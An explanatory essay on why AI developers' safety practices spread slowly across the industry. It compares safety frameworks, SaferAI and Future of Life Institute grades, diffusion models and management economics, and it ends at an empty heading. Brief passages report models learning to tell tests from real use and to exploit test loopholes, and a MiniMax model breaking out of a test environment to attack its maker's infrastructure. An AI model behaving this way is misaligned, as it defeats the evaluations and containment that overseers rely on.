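# Why exemplary firms' AI safety practices rarely diffuse across an industry

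## What it means for a safety practice to spread

Before the American company Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, nine experts in biology and two in chemistry tried to get the model to help with known weapons. Anthropic published their conclusion that the model was good at combining published research and poor at anything that needed a new approach. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, mentioned no test of biological or chemical risk for its flagship model, Mistral Large 3. Two Chinese companies also mentioned none, DeepSeek for V4 and Alibaba Cloud for Qwen 3.5 Max. The comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a nonprofit collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 and seven outside experts graded them.

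Tests like Anthropic's are one of several practices developers use to try to keep their most capable models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. Developers may also guard a model against theft or restrict what the public can do with it. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in an international review of AI risks that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. Where no law requires a practice, it spreads only if other developers choose to adopt it. If one model refuses to help someone with a pathogen, that person can try another, so one company's precautions protect the public only to the extent that other companies take similar ones.

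*Diffusion* is the spread of a practice from the firms that first use it to others in the industry. An *exemplary firm* has the strongest practices in its industry on some stated measure, and a *laggard* is a firm that has not adopted a practice that the leading firms have. "Exemplary" is a relative term. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade from the Future of Life Institute's panel with a C+. Which firm is exemplary also depends on the measure, as OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on risk assessment.

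### What a frontier safety framework contains

Leading developers set out many of these practices in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by then and finds that most have much the same parts. The developer names the risks it will watch for, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without new protection, and promises to test whether a model is near that level. It pairs each threshold with safeguards, including security against theft of the model and limits on how people can use it. Nine of the twelve companies also stated conditions for holding back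 a release if the safeguards were not ready, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's rules on biology illustrate how capability thresholds determine when safeguards are required. A model reaches the company's "High" threshold when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model can reach the next threshold, "Critical", by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5, released in 2026, as High but not Critical.

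A framework also needs someone to make decisions, and the documents are often vague about who that is. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment independently of the executives. DeepSeek, which had no framework when the panel graded it, published a summary of one on 3 December 2026 that is fairly specific on this point. According to 刘's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), a committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal, product and other teams must approve any public release of weights for a model that matches or beats the strongest one already available for download.

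### Open weights and second-tier developers

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer can then screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The developer's filters run on its own service and, as 刘 points out, do not come with the download. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already made.

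A laggard that releases its model's weights can't simply copy an exemplary firm that hosts its models, because a filter on a hosted service is no use once other people can run the model themselves. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy therefore requires the company to test any model it plans to open without the service-level safeguards. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, changed what it trained on. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills. It said it wanted to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. This concern is recognisably the same as in an American framework, but the practice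 is different, so anyone who counted only exact copies of what Anthropic or OpenAI does would miss it.

*Second-tier developers* are those whose best models trail the most capable ones by months but still have many users. Many of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, also release open weights, but that describes how they distribute their models, not how capable the models are. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assessed seven leading Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai) and argued that their systems should be judged by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. It found that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

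One reason to side with the think tank is that a capability threshold such as OpenAI's "High" is a fixed level of ability. A rival eight months behind the leading model will cross it eight months later and will then need safeguards of its own, so the lag only gives the rival time to copy the leaders' precautions.

### Four stages at which a practice can stop

Saying that a practice "has spread" can mean at least four things. Firms may have heard of it (awareness). They may have formally decided or publicly stated that they will use it (adoption). Their staff may carry it out in daily work (implementation). Or the practice may reduce the harm it targets (effect). A practice can reach one stage without reaching the next, and testing models for dangerous abilities offers an example of each failure.

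Awareness of a safety practice has to include the details needed to copy it, which a developer can miss even when leading companies describe the practice in public. The leading developers test for biological risk on a version of the model from which they have removed the trained refusals, since a model that declines to discuss pathogens may still contain a great deal of knowledge about them. A developer that has heard only that its rivals "test for biological risk" could question its ordinary model, get refusals and conclude in good faith that the model is harmless.

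Other firms know about a practice but do not adopt it. In June 2026, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published framework. The Future of Life Institute's panel could credit them in this area for little more than signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". Having signed, they had plainly heard of the idea. DeepSeek adopted a framework six months later.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how a practice can stop after adoption. It published a framework with numerical thresholds, which is more than most laggards had done. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connected a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI could run the test, see a score over the limit and release the model anyway without breaking any rule of its own. Management scholars call this gap *decoupling*, meaning adoption without implementation or implementation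 that does not serve the stated aim, and they have studied it most closely in firms with ISO certificates. There are milder cases. OpenAI does use outside testers, and disclosed that they had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The tests were real, but for the risks of internal use they came too late.

Even a test that staff carry out faithfully may have little effect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer might copy the best procedure in the industry exactly and still learn less about its model than it thinks. Because this weakness is in the practice itself, wider diffusion would spread it too.

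Outsiders can see adoption more easily than implementation, because adoption leaves a document behind and implementation mostly happens out of sight. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results appeared at or before launch. The count shows that most Chinese releases came without a public safety result, but not how many went untested, because companies could have tested in private. Chinese rules do require security assessments before some launches, although as of mid-2026 no binding national rule there dealt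 with risks such as biological weapons.

### How fast adoption spreads: the Bass model

For the speed of adoption there is a standard simple model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe sales of new consumer durables. Let $F$ be the share of firms that have adopted a practice. Then $F$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

The factor $(1 - F)$ is the share of firms that have yet to adopt. In any short period some fraction of them do, for one of two reasons. The term $p$ stands for influence from outside the group, such as a new law or a customer's demand, and it acts with the same strength however many firms have already moved. The term $qF$ stands for imitation, and it grows as more firms adopt. If nobody has adopted at the start, the equation has the solution

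$$F(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(p+q)t}}{1 + (q/p)\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

If $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$ per year, which are close to the averages researchers have found for consumer products, only 3% of firms adopt per year at first. By the time half have adopted, the rate is $(0.03 + 0.19) \times 0.5$, or 11% of all firms per year, because the remaining firms have many more adopters to copy. After ten years, $e^{-4.1}$ is about 0.017 and $F$ is about 81%.

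If imitation weakens to $q = 0.05$ and $p$ stays the same, adoption never speeds up much. About 31% have adopted after ten years, and reaching 81% would take about 32 years. With no imitation, the ten-year figure would be 26%, so weak imitation adds very little. Stronger outside pressure can make up for the missing imitation, as the last row of the table shows.

| Outside influence and imitation | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
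|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.03$, $q = 0.38$ | 33% | 81% | 97% |
| $p = 0.03$, $q = 0.05$ | 16% | 31% | 47% |
| $p = 0.20$, $q = 0.05$ | 67% | 90% | 97% |

For AI developers, these curves are only illustrative. Bass had thousands of buyers in mind, enough for individual quirks to average out, but at most a few dozen developers matter here. With twenty developers, $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.05$, the model predicts about six adopters after ten years. Even if each firm decided independently, chance alone could easily produce four or eight. The model would predict about eight if imitation were more than twice as strong ($q = 0.12$), and more than four even with no imitation at all. An analyst could therefore only guess from the number of adopters how strongly the firms had imitated one another.

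AI developers also don't decide independently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That joint agreement was neither steady outside influence nor one firm copying another. The equation also gives a tiny startup the same weight as a company with a billion users. And in the equation $F$ only rises towards 100%, whereas real firms can refuse permanently, or adopt a practice and later weaken it.

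The most serious limitation of $F$ is that it counts all adopters equally. A company whose thresholds never constrain its decisions raises $F$ as much as one that would cancel a launch over a bad test result. If 81% of firms have adopted a practice, half of those carry it out, and it works in half of the firms that do, then it works in about 20% of all firms.

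## How far AI developers' safety practices differ

Two companies that have both adopted a safety framework may have promised very different things. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) work at SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that rates AI companies' risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their promise at the Seoul summit to publish one. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

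### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The researchers adapted 65 criteria from how older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, manage danger. A company earns points on one criterion for stating how much risk it will accept, and on another for having outside auditors check that it follows its own framework. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework does not mention the practice, and 50% means it describes the practice reasonably well but leaves important gaps. Wording such as "we will" earns a higher score than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the documents, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

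AI companies' safety commitments look weaker when they are scored for strength than when they are simply counted. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight of the twelve companies as having conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% on that practice, and they gave eight companies 25% or less. xAI, one of the four companies that reached 50%, had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

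The criteria fall into four groups, which the researchers call dimensions:

- Risk identification is how a company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is how it sets a limit on acceptable risk and decides which measurements would show that a model is near the limit.
- Risk treatment is its safeguards and its checks that they still work.
- Risk governance is who decides, who can object and who audits the decision.

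The dimensions count equally, so Anthropic's 34% is the average of 26% for identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard. A perfect score would describe an industry with decades of practice, which AI lacks. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean the typical company does 18% of what it could do today. To estimate what companies could do today, the researchers compared them with one another.

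### The peer ceiling

The *peer ceiling* is the score a firm would get if it adopted the best version of each practice found at any of its peers. Suppose three firms are scored on three equally weighted criteria (the figures in this table are invented).

| Criterion | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Limit on acceptable risk | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
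| Emergency drills | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 15% | 55% |

Of the three firms, Firm A leads with 30%. If it adopted Firm B's limit on risk and Firm C's drills, it would reach 55%, the peer ceiling.

The ceiling for the twelve real companies is 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. The ceiling varies considerably across the four dimensions.

| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling | Median to ceiling |
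|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |

The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Graders make mistakes in both directions, and taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select mistakes in a company's favour. Practices from different companies may also overlap. OpenAI has a safety advisory group, the Emirati company G42 has a management committee on AI risk, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its framework. A company with all three would do well on three criteria, though the third might add little to the other two. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a practice that works at one company may not work at another.

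The median makes the industry look better than it is, because it covers only companies that published a framework. Six others, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), had made the Seoul commitment but published no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. If those eight companies counted as zeros, the median of all twenty would be between 10% and 11%.

### Practices that go unused and methods that may not exist

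Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps in governance and in risk analysis have different causes. Governance may have an *adoption problem*, meaning that companies don't use good practices that already exist. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies wouldn't need a scientific advance to have them too. Yet the median AI company scored zero for an executive risk officer and zero for a management risk committee, and seven of the twelve, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit.

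Risk analysis may suffer from an *innovation problem*, in which nobody yet has a good method to copy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but neither it nor any other company says what probability of such harm it would accept. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum share of "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model out of its refusals) that may succeed. The same contrast appears within risk treatment. The ceiling is 74% for security against theft, where AI companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse.

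Diffusion can spread only practices that some developer already has. A lagging developer can quickly appoint a risk officer, but it can't copy a reliable estimate of the chance that its model will help someone start a pandemic if no such estimate exists.

However, a low ceiling is weak evidence that a method is missing. Companies may know how to do something but prefer not to promise it, since a published number is easy to hold against them later. The search for unknown risks seems to be an example. Researchers have published methods for it, and an earlier OpenAI framework assigned a team to find new categories of risk, yet no company scored above 10% on it in SaferAI's study. The adoption problem is therefore probably larger than a comparison of ceilings suggests.

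At least one governance practice has spread widely on paper. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for setting out how they decide whether a model may go ahead, which suggests that companies can converge on a practice when they choose to.

### Good practices outside the leading five

Some of the best safety practices are at less famous companies. Stelling and colleagues identify Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five leaders in model capability. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside this group.

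The researchers offer two explanations. The leaders may have something to learn from companies with weaker models, or those companies may find ambitious promises easy to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company can easily promise to stop work on a model that can design a new pathogen if it has no prospect of building one.

Each explanation seems to fit some cases. Amazon scored highest for security after filling nearly three pages with details, including named encryption standards. It sells cloud computing to other businesses, so it is easy to believe that it can and does take these measures. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits, the highest mark for that criterion, but outsiders have less reason to be confident that it will keep the promise. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose, so some of the marks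 that put G42 third overall, with 24%, may reflect advance knowledge of what the graders value.

A company's governance experience in other areas does not always carry over to its AI safety framework. Microsoft and Amazon are large, old companies with established auditors and boards, yet they scored 25% and 21% on governance, compared with Anthropic's 49%. Perhaps their AI teams have not adopted the parent company's practices, or have adopted them without writing them down.

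### Grades for nine companies

Besides companies' frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index assessed test results, whistleblowing policies, military work, responses to serious incidents and other matters, with 37 indicators in all. The institute sent the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven reviewers graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

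| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

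The largest drop between adjacent companies in the ranking is from Google DeepMind to Meta. Geography explains only part of the pattern, since the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had already described a substantial gap between the top three companies and the rest, but thought that recent steps by some of the lower companies might help to close it by the next edition. Meta then rose from a D to a D+, while Z.ai slipped from a D to a D-, and xAI and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F. Some of this movement may be due to changes in the assessment, which had two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer. Still, the grades show no sign that the lower companies as a group were catching up in the first half of 2026.

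Of the five companies that SaferAI and the institute both assessed, both ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas the institute used a wider range of evidence and put Google DeepMind well ahead. Their agreement on the other three is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading.

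### Documents, silence and judgment

SaferAI scored companies' written policies, which companies don't always follow. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A company can also score well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it, because Stelling and colleagues graded whether a process was present, not how good it was. Conversely, a company with careful internal routines can score too low if it publishes little about them.

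The Future of Life Institute catches some of these mismatches because it draws on wider evidence. Its reviewers found the text of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Missing documents are harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese releases and found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of them, China Economic Review reported in October 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a safety result to only 31.

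Those figures are limited evidence about testing. Nine companies made the 857 releases, an average of about 95 each, so the total probably includes many minor variants alongside the flagship models. The count also goes back to 2021, before most of today's safety practices existed. Measuring how far Chinese practice differs from American practice would require the same count for American companies.

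Some Chinese models may go through tests that their developers never publish. CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise results afterwards. The invitation doesn't show how many companies registered.

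Not disclosing safety tests is a problem even when a developer runs them privately, especially if it releases the model's weights. DeepSeek, for example, had not made clear whether it had tested its V3.2 model for dangerous abilities. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged the model unlikely to be dangerous but argued that someone needs to notice when a later model is dangerous before its weights are released. A private test may protect the public if the developer acts on it, but it gives no assurance to the people who download the model, and other developers can't learn from it.

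Graders also have to use judgment because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one score from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. Closing the gap between Anthropic and Cohere would take almost 70, more than one for every criterion. Small differences in the scores therefore mean very little, but reasonable disagreement over wording is very unlikely to close the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

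SaferAI published a quotation and a reason for each of its scores, so readers can check them. The Future of Life Institute published reviewers' comments but kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed. They evidently disagreed about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where evidence was lacking. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The institute's index also gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text.

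### What has changed since the grading

Some of these results are already out of date. SaferAI gave 34% to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers took that change into account, but they gave DeepSeek's framework an F before DeepSeek published a policy in December.

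MiniMax, one of the Seoul signatories that had published no framework, has also taken safety measures. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and would offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. MiniMax also disclosed that M4 had found ways to break out of a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, and that the company had strengthened its defences in response. SemiAnalysis, whose count stopped in mid-September, had rarely found Chinese developers volunteering safety information about particular models.

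The gap has been narrowing because two lagging companies adopted practices they had lacked, while the company with the highest score withdrew one of its most demanding promises. These changes don't affect the earlier finding that most companies don't use their peers' better practices.

### Whether the leaders deserve to be called exemplary

A C+ is a poor grade for an exemplary firm. When an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings appeared, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies that advertised their concern for safety, such as Anthropic, were far from having strong risk management.

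Some omissions are common to the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. A lagging firm that faithfully copied the leaders in 2026 would therefore not have run one either. The biologists and chemists who probed Claude Opus 4.7 gave Anthropic an expert opinion, which is useful but isn't a controlled measurement. The institute had criticised Anthropic in December 2025 for leaving an uplift trial out of its latest round of risk assessment.

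The leaders also judge their own work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside testers may be unable to verify that a model is safe, and that a company has no obligation to listen to them anyway. The article makes this criticism of every leading developer, including Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one of these self-assessments in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".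 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that copied Anthropic's safeguards and training would therefore be copying practices that were probably not the main reason the risk was low.

In November, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The signers objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause.

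Parts of this criticism have decent replies. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its change of policy publicly and at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened commitments without clear justification. They also report an argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided promises to pause.

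These replies defend Anthropic's place relative to its rivals, which the published measures support, but they don't answer the charge that even the best company falls well short of what the danger requires. If every company matched Anthropic's framework as SaferAI scored it, the median would rise from 18% to 34%, still 20 points below the score for the best practices in all the companies' frameworks combined. A lagging company would do better to copy each practice from whichever company handles it best. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test its models but zero for a management risk committee, for which G42 was the company to copy.

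## Why firms fail to notice or copy better practices

Most AI developers could raise their scores a lot by copying what their peers already do. Economists have studied the same failure to copy in older industries, which have many more firms to compare. *The New Empirical Economics of Management*, a review by Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2014), reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces four times as much value per worker as a plant at the 10th. Differences in machinery and other inputs explain part of that gap, but after allowing for them, the better plant still produces 1.9 times as much.

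Large productivity gaps appear even among makers of nearly identical goods, such as block ice, white bread and cardboard boxes, and these gaps tend to last. About a third of plants were in the same fifth of the productivity ranking five years later, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Productivity gaps also exist inside single companies, so secrecy between rivals can't be the whole explanation. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes a study of 41 units of one American food business. The units used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products. After the researchers allowed for differences in local markets, equipment and several other factors, the best unit was still twice as productive as the worst.

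### The World Management Survey

Management is one possible cause of these gaps, but economists long had little systematic data on it. The World Management Survey began collecting such data in 2002, and by 2021 it covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals in 35 countries (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021, *World Management Survey at 18*). In manufacturing, it scores 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the average is the firm's management score. The practices are basic, such as tracking production, setting sensible targets, and promoting people for performance instead of length of service.

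*Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) describes a double-blind interview that researchers used because they feared managers would give the answers that sounded best. Interviewers telephoned plant managers without telling them that their answers were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about how well the firm was doing. They asked open questions, such as what a visitor walking around the factory could tell about how each person was performing. For tracking performance, a plant got a 1 if it did so haphazardly, with measures that didn't show whether the business was meeting its goals, and a 5 if it did so continuously and showed the results to all staff.

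The scores are fairly reliable. When a second person listened in and scored the same call, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.887 (1 would be perfect agreement). When a different interviewer spoke to a manager at another plant of the same firm, the correlation fell to 0.51. Some of that fall is measurement error, and some reflects real differences between plants in the same firm. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019), which used a separate survey of about 35,000 American plants, found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm.

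Firms vary widely on these basics. In the World Management Survey, about 11% of firms averaged 2 or less and 6% averaged 4 or more. *The international empirics of management* (Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues, 2024) used a related questionnaire in 14 countries and found wide variation within every one, including the highly competitive United States. Good practice is possible even in poor countries, since some firms in the lowest-scoring countries achieve it.

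The effect of these practices is harder to measure. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues compared similar firms in the same country and industry, and found that firms scoring one point higher on the five-point scale had about 26% higher sales per worker. When they followed the same firms over time, a one-point rise was associated with an increase of only about 5%. The smaller figure may be too low, because small changes in a noisy score are hard to measure, but the larger one may partly reflect other advantages of well-run firms. An experiment can separate the effect of the practices from those other advantages, and economists have run one in India.

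AI developers' safety grades rest on weaker evidence than these management scores. SaferAI's researchers read published policies, and the Future of Life Institute had to take companies' official reports as truthful. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own questionnaire, which can record that a firm has a set of performance measures but not how many of them its managers regularly use, something a telephone interviewer can ask. Asking an AI company's engineers how the last worrying test result reached the person who approved the launch would reveal things that no framework contains.

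### What managers believe about their own firms

The World Management Survey ends each interview by asking managers to rate their firm's management from 1 to 10, excluding themselves. Although they have just spent most of an hour describing the firm's practices, most still rate its management too highly, especially in the public sector, Scur and colleagues report. The typical rating is a 7, and managers' ratings are unrelated to the scores their firms earned. A manager who believes the plant is already well run has little reason to look for a better method.

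AI developers have less excuse for this mistake, because outsiders publish their grades. Mistral can see that it received an F, and SaferAI explains every score it gives. But a ranking can correct only the errors that its graders notice, and both the graders and the company may miss that the company's safety tests are badly designed. Defective goods and late deliveries alert a factory's owner to bad management, whereas a bad safety test may produce no visible sign of failure until someone misuses the model.

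Knowing that other firms do better may not be enough to make a firm improve. Scur and colleagues judge that the evidence for giving managers information about other firms' practices is promising but thin. A large programme in India that gave schools information and some support changed neither their management nor their pupils' results, but a similar programme in Mexico raised test scores. Scur and colleagues found much stronger evidence for sending consultants to work alongside a firm's managers.

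### Four reasons a better practice may not spread

Gibbons and Henderson sort the explanations for persistent gaps between firms into four failures:

- *Perception*: managers do not know that they are behind.
- *Inspiration*: they know they are behind but not what to do about it.
- *Motivation*: they know what to do but have too little reason to do it.
- *Implementation*: they know what to do and are trying hard, but cannot get the organisation to do it.

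Each failure needs a different remedy. A published ranking may help a company that hasn't noticed it is behind, but not one that already knows its rank and lacks the staff to improve it. Motivation is a separate problem from knowledge and skill because it depends largely on competition and on who gains from the practice.

Even technically excellent firms can fail to notice better practices. Gibbons and Henderson cite research on companies that made alignment equipment for printing computer chips. Engineers at established firms focused on each machine's separate components and failed to see that competitors had gained a better understanding of how the whole machine performed. An AI company could make the same mistake if it compared its safeguards with a rival's one by one. It might see that both have numerical thresholds but miss that only the rival has a rule for what happens when a model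 crosses one.

Firms fail to copy a better practice when the useful knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people have it but can't easily write it down. The economist Sidney Winter compared this to baking. Even with detailed written instructions for a cake, a beginner would learn faster beside an experienced cook. For the same reason, two AI companies can follow the same written procedure for testing a model and get different results if only one has staff who can tell when the model's poor answer is due to a poor question.

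Practices are hard to implement partly because they often work only in combination. Suppose a test for biological risk has four parts. Staff must remove the model's refusals, ask it good questions, judge its answers correctly, and get the result to someone who can stop the launch. If a company gets each part right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all four right with probability $p^4$. That is about 41% at $p = 0.8$ and about 81% at $p = 0.95$, so a company nearly as good as the leader at every step could succeed only half as often. These figures are illustrative, and a test with one weak part may still be worth something.

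### The experiment in Indian textile plants

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts tested whether a lack of knowledge was holding firms back. Starting in 2008, they worked with 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai that owned 28 plants between them. They randomly assigned some plants to receive several months of free consulting from Accenture. The control plants received visits to collect data but no help making changes.

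The consultants promoted 38 practices, most of them standard in factories in richer countries. They included recording defects, tracking stock, and maintaining machines on a schedule rather than waiting for a breakdown. In the first year, the plants that received help became about 17% more productive than they would otherwise have been. Scur and colleagues converted this effect to the survey's measure of management quality. A rise of one standard deviation, roughly the distance between an average firm and a clearly good one, raised productivity by about 10%, in line with the earlier survey results.

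The owners could have done all this earlier and profited from it. When the researchers looked into why they hadn't, lack of knowledge was a common reason. Some owners hadn't known of a practice. Others had heard of it but doubted it was worth the trouble, and told the consultants it would never work in their factory. Even free expert advice didn't persuade every firm to take up every practice.

Seventeen firms in one trade and one region is a small sample. But Scur and colleagues report similar results from consulting experiments with other kinds of small and medium-sized firms in several countries, so the central finding probably isn't limited to Indian weavers. It may not extend to much larger or more sophisticated firms, which can afford to hire consultants.

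When several of the researchers returned in 2017, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted during the experiment, though they were still better managed and more productive than the control plants. The firms most often blamed the departure of managers and directors' lack of time. Keeping half of the practices for so many years without outside help is respectable, but it shows that a company may not keep a practice it has adopted.

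The practices had spread widely from the plants in the experiment to other plants owned by the same firms, but barely to other firms. An owner could see the results in one plant's accounts and send its managers to the next plant, but a competitor could do neither. The practices barely spread between firms even though they made money for whoever adopted them and the industry's methods were no secret. A safety practice that brings its user no profit would presumably spread even more slowly.

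Practices also spread through acquisitions in other industries. Bloom, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *Management and Firm Dynamism*, used American census data to follow factories that were sold. When a well-managed firm bought a plant, the plant's management score, productivity and sales all rose. AI safety practices could spread in the same way if a careful developer bought a careless one, but the public can hardly rely on that.

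### Why transfers fail inside one company

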